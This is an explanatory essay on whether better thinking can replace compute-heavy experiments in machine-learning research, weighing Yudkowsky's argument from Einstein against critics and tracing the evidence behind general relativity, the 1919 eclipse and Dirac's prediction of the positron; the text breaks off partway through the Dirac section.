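# Theory-first predictions in physics and whether insight can replace experiment in machine learning

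## What is the claim that insight can replace experiment?

Research on artificial intelligence depends mainly on thinking and computing power, or compute. The thinking involves coming up with ideas, choosing which to test and interpreting the results, while compute is used to run the tests. AI systems now do a growing share of the thinking, and the companies that build them aim to automate most of the rest. But adding compute requires chip factories and data centres that take years to build. If thinking becomes plentiful while compute for experiments stays scarce, can better thinking make up for the missing experiments?

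Some writers who think insight can replace experiment in machine learning point to physics. Physicists predicted that the Sun's gravity bends starlight, that the electron has a positively charged counterpart (the positron), that a particle now known as the Higgs boson exists, and that moving masses send out gravitational waves, all before anyone had observed them. Each is a theory-first prediction, a specific claim about something unobserved that is derived from a theory before the measurement that tests it. They reason that if Einstein could work out gravity largely in his head, perhaps a capable enough researcher, human or machine, could learn by thinking much of what others learn from experiments. A computational physicist and the head of a leading AI company are among those who doubt that the physics examples do much to support this conclusion.

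### Thinking and compute in AI research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks) finish research tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The central ideas still came mostly from people. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026), the researchers in charge of the first stage of training credited humans with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, a September 2026 model. For its November successor, some described ideas they had developed in conversation with an AI assistant.

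OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30% of their team's compute. This hypothetical trade gives a rough measure of the agents' value relative to compute, but it probably reflects the value of fast engineering more than that of insight.

It is unclear whether a shortage of compute will hold research back. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, call the evidence mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scales, yet researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small ones. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated that thinking and compute were strong substitutes in one economic model and strong complements in another. Mowshowitz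 (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, relays an assessment of the AI company Anthropic by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that recent progress there was about twice its earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and observed no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration.

### What an experiment is in machine learning

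A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It takes in a list of numbers, which may encode a sentence or a picture, and outputs another list, such as a probability for every word that could come next. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong these outputs are on a set of examples, and training adjusts the parameters to lower it.

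Researchers usually train networks by gradient descent. At each step, the computer calculates how much a slight increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss, then moves all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it. Each step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss and η for the step size. The step size, the width of the network and the number of layers are hyperparameters, which are settings that the researcher chooses before training.

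A researcher cannot tell from these definitions what loss a given choice will lead to, and ordinarily finds out by training a network and measuring the loss. An experiment in machine learning is therefore usually a training run, or a set of runs that differ in one respect, such as the data or a hyperparameter. Companies run many of these at small scale before the expensive run that produces a finished model. Practitioners often call these small runs "derisking runs", according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry.

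Preparatory work takes most of the money. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, with only some 10% going to the final runs of released models. The shares were about 23% and 12% for two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. The remainder covers synthetic training data and unreleased models as well as experiments, and three companies are a small sample. Even so, a researcher who could predict the results of experiments would save a good part of this money.

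*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is a direct attempt to measure this kind of saving. Jaffe and Sherburn gave AI models and 24 human experts eight research problems, with a budget of 40 hours on a single H100, a chip widely used for AI. The models and experts only proposed experiments and interpreted results, while the same separate AI system wrote and ran the code for all of them. Performance was measured as a compute multiplier, which is 2 for a researcher who needs 20 hours to reach a score that took the best human attempt 40 hours. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, reached 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37.

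So better thinking already replaces some compute, at least on small problems with quick and clean scoring. It does so mainly by choosing better experiments, which the model still had to run. Jaffe and Sherburn separately asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments without running them. The models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of guessing that the next score will equal the last one and the best accuracy that random variation between runs allows. Of 540 submissions they had an AI model classify, none contained a component new to the literature. The physics examples are meant to support a much stronger claim, that a thinker can skip most of the experiments and still arrive at a new and correct theory.

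### Yudkowsky's argument from Einstein

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made the best-known version of this case in two essays. *Einstein's Arrogance* (2007) opens with an anecdote in which a journalist asks Einstein what he would do if the eclipse observations of 1919 contradicted general relativity, his theory of gravity. Einstein replies that he would feel sorry for the good Lord, because the theory is correct. Yudkowsky defends this reply, which sounds like a refusal to let experiment decide, with an argument about amounts of evidence.

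The count measures evidence in bits, and each bit halves the number of wrong candidates, on average. Suppose there are 100 million possible theories, all equally likely at the start, and exactly one is right. The count then runs as follows.

| Evidence in bits | Wrong theories still standing (average) | Probability of the right theory |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 million | 0.000001% |
| 10 | about 98,000 | 0.001% |
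| 20 | about 95 | 1% |
| 27 | 0.75 | 57% |
| 34 | 0.006 | 99.4% |

A test that a wrong theory has a one-in-a-million chance of passing provides only about 20 bits of evidence, which would narrow 100 million candidate theories to roughly a hundred. It takes 27 bits to make the right theory more likely than not, and just seven more to reach 99% confidence. About four-fifths of the evidence needed for that confidence therefore goes into picking out the theory, before anyone tries to convince colleagues.

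Yudkowsky concludes from this that Einstein must already have had enough evidence to single out the equations when he wrote them down. It would be an odd coincidence, he argues, if Einstein had just enough evidence to notice the theory but too little to trust it. Because human brains use evidence inefficiently, Einstein probably had far more than the minimum. On this view, the eclipse expedition showed the public what Einstein already had good reason to believe.

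The arithmetic is sound, but it describes a theorist who reached the right theory because of the evidence. One reader objected in a comment on the essay that most theorists who feel sure are wrong, and that Einstein could have been "a lucky draw from the same process". Suppose that a thousand theorists each have 17 bits of evidence, which leaves each of them with about 760 candidate theories, and that each champions one of these at random. The chance that at least one theorist picks the correct theory is then about 73%. People would remember that theorist as a genius who knew the answer before the experiment, although the evidence justified a confidence of only about 0.1%.

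Yudkowsky argues in *Einstein's Speed* (2008) that the space of theories is too large for luck and that Einstein succeeded several times in a row. Repeated success is some evidence against luck, since at odds of one in 760, two independent lucky guesses would occur about once in 580,000 tries. But Einstein's successes shared guiding ideas, so they were not independent. Yudkowsky himself warns that history remembers those who got there first on the least evidence, which makes such reasoning look more reliable than it is. Before the test, colleagues also cannot easily tell a theorist with 34 bits from an equally confident one with 17.

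### Where the evidence could have come from

If Einstein had so many bits of evidence, an obvious source would be an anomaly, a measured result that the accepted theory does not reproduce. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit rotates by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). Yudkowsky believes that Einstein used this figure only as a final check, but we need the historical documents to establish what he actually used.

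On Yudkowsky's account, Einstein relied mainly on the other laws of physics. Einstein had based special relativity on the idea that nobody in a closed room can detect the room's speed, and he then looked for a theory in which nobody in the room could detect its acceleration either. He knew that the mass that resists a push and the mass that gravity acts on are always equal, which suggested that gravity is a kind of inertia. The new theory also had to agree with special relativity and conserve energy and momentum. Together these requirements ruled out most conceivable equations, and Einstein chose the simplest theory that met them. Yudkowsky describes this as learning the "character of physical law" from known laws and using it to predict the next one. He says Einstein was "still data-driven", but with older data that had reached him compressed into laws.

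Yudkowsky imagines another Earth where physicists patch Newton's theory with one correction after another, for Mercury, starlight and clocks in aeroplanes, and unify the patches only at the end. They would then insist that nobody could have found the unified theory without all those measurements. His point is that the amount of data a civilisation uses doesn't show how little would have been enough. He still advises against relying on insight in place of experiment unless experiments are very costly or dangerous, which is roughly the position of a researcher without enough compute.

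Yudkowsky and Nate Soares extended the argument to AI in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* on its companion website. They concede that experiments slow things down, and compare the problem to a three-hour shopping trip with two hours spent on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse makes the whole trip only two and a half times as fast, because the hour in the shop remains. But they expect fast thinkers to reduce the time spent on experiments as well. Sometimes old observations already contain the answer. Sometimes a quicker test is just as good, many rough tests in parallel can replace a slow and careful one, or a single complicated experiment can settle several questions for someone able to untangle the results. And sometimes an engineer can build a device that works whichever theory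 is true.

Most of these are ways to get more out of experiments. Only the first and the last do without a new one, and general relativity is the case that Yudkowsky and Soares offer for the first. They argue that the fit with Mercury had already shown the theory to be right, so the wait for the eclipse held up no real progress. (They put that wait at eight years. Einstein completed the theory in November 1915, so it was about three and a half.)

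### The case against

The boldest statement of the claim comes from Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message*. He writes that a superintelligence connected to a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple. Information theory seems at first to allow this. One frame of 640 by 480 pixels, at 24 bits per pixel, contains about seven million bits, and singling out one theory among 100 million takes about 27 bits.

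The computational physicist who blogs as titotal replied in 2023 that nearly all of those bits are irrelevant to gravity. A picture from a 400-megapixel camera with the lens cap on is a large file but contains almost no information. Similarly, once the first twenty frames of a falling apple have established a constant acceleration, the twenty-first adds very little. Many laws also fit that acceleration. The camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, the ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or objects might respond to some unseen property like electric charge. Newton's explanation is at a disadvantage because it requires an object outside the picture some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in it. Two apples falling side by side even count as evidence against it, since they don't visibly move towards each other.

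Two apples do attract each other, but far too weakly for a webcam to detect. If they weigh 100 grams each and are half a metre apart, the force is between two and three trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes several billion times harder. Detecting such a force requires removing everything else that moves the apples. Henry Cavendish did this in the eighteenth century with heavy lead balls, a delicate balance and an enclosure that kept out draughts. As titotal says, experiments of that kind do not happen by accident. Cavendish's result also illustrates the free parameter, a number that a theory does not fix and that someone must measure. Newton's law gives the force between masses m and M at distance r as GmM/r², but the value of G cannot be worked out by thinking about the law.

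The argument is strong against the webcam example and weaker against the essays on Einstein. titotal grants that an AI with the same experimental record as humanity could discover the laws of physics much faster than humanity did, and that real systems will have far more data than a few frames. Yudkowsky agrees that the data must contain the necessary information. They still disagree about whether, on a given question, existing observations are already enough to distinguish the right answer from its rivals.

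Insight does not seem able to replace experiment in present-day particle physics. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, proposes treating intelligence as economists treat any other input and asking how much more of it would help. Extra pilots, for example, do little for an air force that has run out of planes. Amodei lists several factors that can limit the value of more intelligence, including the speed of the physical world and a lack of data. Particle physicists, his example of the latter, have many ingenious theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. He doubts that superintelligence would help them drastically, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

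The example still held in January 2026, when *Is Particle Physics Dead, Dying, or Just Hard?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reviewed the state of the field. The 27-kilometre collider near Geneva had found the Higgs boson, the last missing piece of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of the known particles. Physicists had also built the collider to find parts of a more complete theory, which might explain dark matter, for example, but it had not found any.

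Amodei thinks data is not always the limit. The bacterial system behind the gene-editing technique CRISPR was known in the 1980s, but it took another 25 years for people to see that it could be used to edit genes. He takes this and similar cases as signs that more and better researchers could speed up the major discoveries in biology tenfold or more. Over longer periods, he expects intelligence to overcome many shortages, for example through new instruments. This would still require experiments, but they would be better chosen and happen sooner.

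### Three questions to keep apart

The claim involves several questions that are easy to confuse, including how much data went into the famous predictions. By Yudkowsky's own account, the evidence had to exist already, as measurements, anomalies or older laws that summarized earlier measurements, so one can look for it for each prediction.

A theory can be easy to write down but very expensive to test, and until it is tested, other researchers have trouble telling a correct theory from wrong ones that are stated confidently. For AI research, the expense of testing matters at least as much as where the ideas come from, because the compute goes into the tests.

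The last question is whether the results of training runs in machine learning are as closely related as the laws of physics. Einstein could infer one law from others because the laws have a great deal in common. If training results do too, a few small runs and a good theory might be enough to determine the results of large ones. Otherwise, even a researcher as able as Einstein would have to train the network to find out the result.

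## How much evidence did Einstein have for general relativity?

In general relativity, mass and energy curve space and time, and a falling body follows the straightest path that the curvature allows. Einstein began work on the theory in 1907 and presented its final equations on 25 November 1915. He had few measurements of gravity, but one was extremely precise, and he also had several well-tested laws that any new theory had to agree with. This evidence led him to curved space-time, but he still believed in the wrong equations for more than two years.

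### Equal fall

In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly at any distance. This conflicts with Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity, in which no influence travels faster than light. Einstein tried the obvious repair, which was to give gravity a finite speed and change as little else as possible, but he gave it up, as Norton (2005) recounts in *Einstein, Nordström and the Early Demise of Scalar, Lorentz Covariant Theories*. In the repaired theory, a body moving sideways fell more slowly than one released from rest, so a hot gas, with its faster molecules, fell more slowly than a cold one.

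Einstein's objection was that all bodies fall with the same acceleration. This means that a body's inertial mass, which resists a push, equals its gravitational mass, which gravity acts on. According to *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026), Newton tested this equality with pendulums to one part in a thousand, and the Hungarian physicist Loránd Eötvös tested it to one part in a billion. Eötvös hung weights of different materials from the ends of a delicate beam. Gravity pulls each weight in proportion to its gravitational mass, while the Earth's rotation throws it outwards in proportion to its inertial mass, so a mismatch would have turned the beam.

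Agreement between inertial and gravitational mass to one part in a billion provides about 30 bits of evidence against any theory that allows them to have any ratio. By Yudkowsky's count, 27 bits are enough to make one theory among 100 million more likely than not. But the 30 bits don't help choose between theories that build in the equality, and Einstein's was not the only such theory.

Einstein does not seem to have needed this precision. He recalled in 1933 that he had never seriously doubted the law, and that he thought he had learned of Eötvös's experiments only later. Those experiments could not have settled his objection about the hot gas. The slowing is roughly the square of the molecules' speed divided by the square of the speed of light. For air at room temperature, that is a few trillionths, hundreds of times too small for Eötvös to detect. Einstein rejected the repaired theory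 because he trusted a simple rule to much greater accuracy than anyone had tested it. Norton thinks he had only slender grounds for doing so.

Because all objects fall at the same rate, a person in a closed lift who drops a ball cannot tell whether the lift is standing on the Earth or accelerating through empty space. In 1907 Einstein assumed that no other experiment could reveal the difference either, an assumption physicists now call the equivalence principle. It let him calculate the effects of acceleration and attribute the same effects to gravity. For example, a light beam that crosses an accelerating lift curves towards the floor, so gravity should bend light. He also concluded that clocks run slower in stronger gravity, which should make sunlight slightly redder, an effect known as the gravitational redshift.

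### Conservation laws and borrowed mathematics

By 1912 Einstein had a theory of gravitational fields that do not change with time, but it violated the conservation of momentum. He changed the theory's main equation to restore conservation, but the equivalence principle then held only in infinitely small regions. In *Einstein's Conflicting Heuristics*, Norton (2020) sees this as typical of Einstein, who drew inspiration from grand principles but compromised them when they conflicted with more ordinary requirements, above all the conservation of energy and momentum. The theory also had to agree with Newton's wherever gravity is weak and bodies move slowly, a condition known as the Newtonian limit.

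Some of Einstein's grand principles were poor guides. He had hoped to explain a body's inertia entirely by the presence of other masses, but the finished theory does not do this. Norton argues that the principles alone could not have led him to the theory. *Einstein's Speed* gives most of the credit to the thought experiment about the closed room and mentions the conservation laws only briefly, but on Norton's account the conservation laws deserve more emphasis than the thought experiment.

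Einstein also needed mathematics that he did not know. In 1912 he turned to his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, who introduced him to the nineteenth-century theory of curved spaces founded by Bernhard Riemann. Its central object is the metric, a set of numbers at every point that fixes the distance to neighbouring points. In four-dimensional space-time, the metric has ten numbers at each point. Newton's theory has only one, the gravitational potential, and one equation for it, so Einstein now had to find ten equations.

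Renn reports in *Standing on the Shoulders of a Dwarf* that Einstein wrote down the correct equations for weak fields in 1912. He then discarded them because he and Grossmann wrongly believed that the equations failed to reproduce Newton's law. They made this mistake because Einstein had assumed that a weak, unchanging field alters only the one number in the metric that governs time. In the final theory, it also alters the numbers that govern space.

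So Einstein rejected the right equations because of good evidence, the success of Newton's law. Counting bits assumes that the theorist correctly works out what each theory implies, and this was a large part of the difficulty in 1912. In 1913, Einstein and Grossmann published different equations, based mainly on the conservation of energy and momentum. Historians call this the *Entwurf* theory, after the German word for "draft".

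### Mercury's orbit

Mercury's orbit is an ellipse, and the point closest to the Sun, the perihelion, slowly moves around the Sun. The pull of the other planets accounts for about 530 arcseconds of this motion per century. In Einstein's day, astronomers put the unexplained remainder at 45 arcseconds, give or take 5 (the modern figure is 43). Some attributed this remainder to an undiscovered planet.

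In general relativity the perihelion advances on each orbit by the angle

6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²)),

where G is Newton's constant, M the mass of the Sun, c the speed of light, a half the long axis of the ellipse, and e the eccentricity, which measures how far the ellipse departs from a circle. For the Sun, GM/c² is 1.477 kilometres. Mercury has a = 57.9 million kilometres and e = 0.206. The formula gives 5.02 × 10⁻⁷ radians, or 0.1035 arcseconds, per orbit. Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, so the total is 43.0 arcseconds. The theory contains no free parameter that Einstein could have adjusted to improve the fit.

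Einstein tested an earlier version of his theory against Mercury's orbit, so Mercury was more than the final check described in *Einstein's Speed*. He and his friend Michele Besso calculated Mercury's perihelion motion from this earlier version, the *Entwurf* theory, in some fifty pages of notes, most of them written in June 1913. Historians obtained a copy in the late 1980s, and *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury* (Janssen and Renn, 2021) describes the calculations. The *Entwurf* theory gives about 18 arcseconds per century, which is 5/12 of the final theory's value.

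Their first result was 1,821 arcseconds, more than three times the effect of all the other planets together, and Einstein wrote next to it that he had checked it independently. They had used a mass for the Sun that was ten times too large, and because their formula squared the mass, the result was a hundred times too large. Both men found the mistake, then looked for the missing 25 arcseconds or so in other effects, such as the Sun's rotation, but the effect of the rotation was far too small and had the wrong sign.

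Einstein kept quiet about the 18 arcseconds and went on working on the theory. Janssen and Renn consider this perfectly rational. A prediction of 1,800 arcseconds would have refuted the theory, whereas one that covered less than half of the gap was only disappointing. That seems right, since something else near the Sun might have supplied the rest. But if a theory can survive predicting 18 arcseconds, a prediction of 43 is less decisive evidence for it than it seems.

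Suppose a wrong theory could have produced any value between 50 arcseconds backwards and 50 forwards with equal probability. It would land within 5 arcseconds of the observed 45 about one time in ten, so the match is worth roughly 3.3 bits of evidence. The match was much stronger evidence against Newton's theory with no undiscovered matter. But most of the evidence for favoring general relativity over the whole range of theories one might invent had to come from elsewhere.

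Mercury's orbit influenced Einstein's search before he finished the theory. In a December 1907 letter, cited in the Einstein Papers Project's *The Einstein-Besso Manuscript on the Motion of the Perihelion of Mercury*, he hoped that a new theory of gravity would explain the anomaly in the orbit. In November 1915 he told the physicist Arnold Sommerfeld that the *Entwurf* theory's failure to explain the anomaly was one of his reasons for giving it up. It was probably not the main reason, since he had known about the failure for more than two years.

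His other reasons were theoretical. He had wanted the theory to treat a rotating observer's viewpoint as equivalent to any other. *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence* (2022) describes a test of this in the 1913 notes, which Einstein thought the theory passed because he had made an algebra mistake. In 1915 he found that the theory failed the test. He also discovered a flaw in his argument that the *Entwurf* equations were the only ones possible.

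Einstein successfully calculated Mercury's orbit on 18 November 1915, a week before the final equations. The calculation showed him that the numbers describing space do change in a weak field. According to Janssen and Renn, this freed him from his 1912 assumption that they do not, which had turned him away from the right equations. Mercury therefore helped him reach the final theory as well as confirming it, though he did not derive the equations from the figure of 43 arcseconds per century.

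Yudkowsky also writes that Einstein made no mistakes that required further experimental evidence to correct. Strictly, this is true, although the correction took more than two years. Einstein made it using better reasoning and an anomaly that astronomers had known about since the nineteenth century. Yudkowsky takes Einstein's confidence as a sign of ample evidence, but Einstein was no less confident in the *Entwurf* theory, which had the wrong equations. In March 1914 he wrote to Besso that he no longer doubted the correctness of that whole system, whether or not the coming eclipse observations succeeded.

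Historians disagree about how Einstein recovered. Norton (2000), in *Nature is the Realisation of the Simplest Conceivable Mathematical Ideas*, writes that Einstein came to believe he had lost three years by neglecting mathematical simplicity, an idea he had earlier been hostile to. In *Untying the Knot*, Janssen and Renn argue that physical reasoning led him to the equations and that he put the mathematical argument first only when justifying them. In both accounts, he did more than write down the simplest theory with the right properties.

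### Nordström's rival theory

The Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström took the route Einstein had given up in 1907. Between 1912 and 1914 he developed a theory of gravity within special relativity, describing the field by a single number at each point, much as Newton's theory does. With Einstein's help, he made it conserve energy and respect the equality of inertial and gravitational mass. Norton suggests that "Einstein–Nordström theory" would be a fairer name. Einstein's hot-gas argument had ruled out only one version of the approach, but he had taken it to rule out all of them.

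In early 1914 Einstein and the Dutch physicist Adriaan Fokker found that Nordström's theory was also a theory of curved space-time. In that theory, gravity changes the lengths of rods and the rates of clocks, so no instrument can measure the flat space-time that the theory starts from. Its field equation can be written R = kT, where R is a single number summarising the curvature at a point, T is a measure of the matter there and k is a constant. Two quite different approaches, both constrained by special relativity, the equal fall of all bodies and conservation laws, therefore led to curved space-time, which supports Yudkowsky's view that the older laws contained a good deal of information about the next one.

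Nordström's theory and general relativity describe different kinds of curvature, however, and so make different predictions. In Nordström's theory, gravity stretches space and time by the same factor at each point. This stretching does not change the path of a light ray, so starlight should pass the Sun without bending. Mercury's perihelion should move backwards, by one sixth of the amount it moves forwards in general relativity.

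| Theory | Extra motion of Mercury's perihelion (arcseconds per century) | Bending of starlight at the Sun's edge (arcseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Newton | 0 | 0, or 0.87 if light has weight |
| Nordström | −7 | 0 |
| *Entwurf* (1913) | 18 | 0.87 |
| General relativity (1915) | 43 | 1.75 |
| Observed by 1919 | 45 ± 5 | 1.98 ± 0.18 and 1.61 ± 0.45 |

In 1913 there were no results on the bending of light or the redshift, and the Einstein Papers Project describes Nordström's theory as a serious competitor. Besso worked out Mercury's motion in this theory too, on a page included in the Project's *Einstein and Besso Manuscript*. Mercury's orbit fit the *Entwurf* theory better, but neither theory explained it.

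Theory alone could not have decided between general relativity and its rivals. *What is (not) wrong with scalar gravity?* re-examines Einstein's two main theoretical arguments against single-number theories of gravity and finds that neither justifies rejecting them. The simplest such theory is consistent, but it contradicts later experiments. Mathematicians have since proved that Einstein's equations are nearly unique, but only under assumptions that Nordström's theory does not satisfy.

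The evidence available to Einstein was therefore enough to make curved space-time a good bet, but not enough to single out his equations without Mercury. He came to see it differently, and in 1952 he told the physicist Max Born that the equations would be convincing even without the three classic tests, because they remove a fixed framework that acts on everything and that nothing can act on. Norton replies that no deeper principle forbids such a framework, and that whether nature has one is a question for experiment.

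### The bending of starlight

In 1911 Einstein used the equivalence principle to calculate that a ray grazing the Sun should bend by about 0.87 arcseconds. Newton's theory gives the same figure for a particle moving at the speed of light. The final theory doubles this angle because it also includes the curvature of space, which bends the ray by an equal amount. The full angle is 4GM/(c²R), where R is the Sun's radius of 696,000 kilometres. This comes to 1.75 arcseconds, about the width of a two-centimetre coin seen from 2.4 kilometres away.

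Astronomers can test this during a total eclipse, when the Moon hides the Sun and stars close to it become visible. They photograph these stars and measure how far each one has shifted compared with photographs taken at night some months earlier or later. Several teams travelled to the Crimea for the eclipse of 21 August 1914. *The 1919 measurement of the deflection of light* (Will, 2014) reports that after war broke out, the Russians sent many of the astronomers home, interned others and seized much of the equipment. The weather would have prevented useful observations anyway.

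The British expeditions of 1919 had more luck. Frank Dyson, the Astronomer Royal, had noticed that the Sun would stand in front of an unusually bright star cluster during the eclipse of 29 May. Arthur Eddington went to the island of Príncipe off West Africa, where cloud left him two usable plates with about five stars each. A second team, at Sobral in Brazil, had clear skies and two instruments. The astrographic telescope, built to photograph a wide area of sky, lost focus during the eclipse. The other instrument, with a four-inch lens that may have been brought as a backup, produced the best pictures.

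| Instrument | 1919 result (arcseconds) | New measurement of the plates, published in 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Sobral, four-inch lens | 1.98 ± 0.18 | 1.90 ± 0.11 |
| Príncipe, astrographic | 1.61 ± 0.45 | plates lost |
| Sobral, astrographic | 0.93 or 1.52, discarded | 1.55 ± 0.34 |

In 1980 the philosophers John Earman and Clark Glymour argued that the discarded plates were about as good as the Príncipe plates, and that Eddington's bias towards Einstein had affected his treatment of the evidence. Popular versions turned this into an accusation of fraud. *Einstein’s Speed* repeats a milder version, that the measurement was too imprecise and favoured Einstein's theory essentially by luck.

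The documents and the plates are evidence against this. Kennefick (2007), in *Not Only Because of Theory*, concludes from letters and worksheets that Dyson's team discarded the plates without Eddington's involvement, and Dyson was sceptical of general relativity. Dyson's first draft averaged the results from the two Sobral instruments to get 1.83 arcseconds. Eddington objected that it was arbitrary to combine a result that disagreed with the theory with one that agreed, just to get closer to the theory's prediction.

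The astrographic plates were hard to interpret because the Sun's heat could have slightly changed the telescope's magnification. That would shift every star, and part of the shift could be mistaken for the bending of light or hide it. Dyson's team obtained 0.93 arcseconds by estimating the change in magnification from the blurred plates, and 1.52 by assuming that the magnification had not changed. The new measurement used both coordinates of each star, where the 1919 team had used only one, and came out close to the higher value.

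Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody (2020), in *The 1919 eclipse results that verified General Relativity and their later detractors*, also found a statistical error in Earman and Glymour's 1980 critique. Earman and Glymour had treated the scatter among the discarded plates as the full uncertainty of their average, which ignores any fault common to all the plates. When Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody combined all three sets of data, each standard method they used gave a value slightly above Einstein's.

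If the stated error of the four-inch eclipse result is correct, the result favours Einstein's value of 1.75 arcseconds over half that value, 0.87, by about 26 bits. That figure is surely too high, because later eclipse measurements ranged from three quarters to one and a third times Einstein's value, and Kennefick suspects that most teams underestimated their errors. If the true error was twice the stated one, the evidence shrinks to under seven bits, or odds of roughly a hundred to one. That is still good evidence for Einstein's value over half of it, but it does little to distinguish general relativity from an unknown theory that predicts, say, 1.9 arcseconds.

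### Did the wait for a test delay progress?

On the companion website to If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the eight-year wait for the 1919 eclipse held up no real progress. The eight years began in 1911, when Einstein first published a figure for the bending of starlight and asked astronomers to look for it. He had not yet developed the general theory, and his figure was wrong by a factor of two until November 1915, more than halfway through the wait.

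An earlier test might well have helped Einstein by showing him which of his assumptions to give up. The *Entwurf* theory also predicted about 0.87 arcseconds, because it left space uncurved in a weak field. Without the war and the clouds, the astronomers in the Crimea could have found roughly twice the bending he expected, fifteen months before he worked out why. They might not have measured it well enough, though, since the stars near the Sun during the 1919 eclipse were unusually favourable.

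The claim is more plausible for the three and a half years after November 1915, although theorists were working on the theory during that time. The German astronomer Karl Schwarzschild published an exact solution for the field of a single mass in January 1916, and the Dutch astronomer Willem de Sitter introduced the theory to British readers the same year.

The fit with Mercury already supported the theory, but other evidence seemed to contradict it. In 1917 Charles St. John, at the Mount Wilson Observatory in California, reported that he could not find the predicted redshift in sunlight. Eddington, who wanted the theory to be true, called such results "rather a severe blow" in a letter of December 1918, a few months before he sailed. In July 1919 American astronomers reported no bending of light on plates from two earlier eclipses. Someone who weighed all this before the British results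 came out could reasonably have favoured Einstein, but could have been certain only by ignoring some of the data. Einstein turned out to be right to ignore it, and St. John reversed his verdict on the redshift after the eclipse results had been accepted.

The website also says that the 1919 measurements agreed "precisely" with the theory, but their errors were about 10% and 26% of the predicted value. Dyson wanted the observation repeated before he considered the matter closed. In 1922 an American team in Australia measured 1.72 ± 0.11 arcseconds, but eclipse results hardly improved over the next fifty years. Nobody measured the redshift reliably until 1960, when Robert Pound and Glen Rebka compared gamma rays at the top and bottom of a tower at Harvard. Will partly blames the shortage of convincing tests for the decline of interest in general relativity from the 1920s onwards. Interest revived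 in the 1960s, when new astronomical discoveries gave physicists a use for the theory and better instruments let them test it.

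## How did Dirac's equation lead to the positron?

When the British physicist Paul Dirac predicted the positron in 1931, he seems to have had no unexplained observation to check his theory against, whereas Einstein could check his equations against the anomaly in Mercury's orbit. *P.A.M. Dirac and the Discovery of Quantum Mechanics* describes the prediction as "based purely on faith in theory" and says it may be the only successful one of its kind in fundamental physics. But Dirac had good grounds for that faith, because he derived the particle from an equation that already reproduced several careful measurements. He needed more than three years, and help from his critics, to accept what the equation implied.

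### What Dirac required of the equation

Quantum mechanics describes an electron by a wave function, ψ, from which physicists calculate the probability of each possible result of a measurement. By 1927 the theory worked well for slow electrons, except that it gave an electron in an atom only half as many states as experimenters observed. Samuel Goudsmit and George Uhlenbeck had fixed this by assuming that every electron spins with an angular momentum of ħ/2 (ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π) and acts as a small magnet. The magnet had to be twice as strong as classical physics predicts for that spin. With these assumptions, theorists could also reproduce the fine structure of hydrogen's spectrum, the splitting of its lines into closely spaced ones.

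Physicists therefore had the right numbers but had put them in by hand. In *The Quantum Theory of the Electron* (1928), Dirac asked why the electron should have these particular properties. He suspected that spin would follow from a theory consistent with special relativity, so he required an equation that keeps the same form for all observers moving at constant velocity. He also required it to be first order in time, meaning it contains the rate at which the wave function ψ changes but not the rate at which that rate changes. The wave function at one moment then determines it at every later moment, as the general rules of quantum mechanics require.

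In special relativity, a particle's energy E, momentum p and mass m satisfy

E² = p²c² + m²c⁴.

Because E appears squared, turning this directly into a wave equation gives one that is second order in time, known as the Klein–Gordon equation. Dirac looked for an expression for E itself. Relativity treats space and time alike, so an equation that is first order in time must be first order in space too. In modern notation this leaves

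E = c(α₁p₁ + α₂p₂ + α₃p₃) + βmc²,

where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the momentum in the three directions of space. Squaring the right-hand side has to give back p²c² + m²c⁴. Each of the four coefficients must therefore have a square of 1, and the cross terms must cancel, so that α₁α₂ + α₂α₁ = 0, for example. No ordinary numbers satisfy both conditions, but matrices (square tables of numbers) can, because the result of multiplying two matrices depends on their order. Two-by-two matrices supply only three of the four coefficients, so Dirac used four-by-four ones, and ψ acquired four components instead of one.

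The new equation gave the electron a spin of ħ/2 without any further assumption. It also gave the electron exactly the magnetic strength that Goudsmit and Uhlenbeck had assumed. To a first approximation, its energy levels for hydrogen agreed with earlier calculations by others that already matched experiment. None of these results was new, but Dirac had not adjusted anything to get them. They gave physicists a strong reason to take the equation seriously when it also produced an unwelcome result.

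### Electrons with negative energy

The relation between energy and momentum has two square roots:

E = ±√(p²c² + m²c⁴).

An electron at rest can thus have an energy of +mc² or −mc², which is plus or minus 0.511 million electronvolts (MeV). Half the solutions of Dirac's equation have negative energy. An electron in such a state would have less energy the faster it moved and would have to absorb energy to come to rest.

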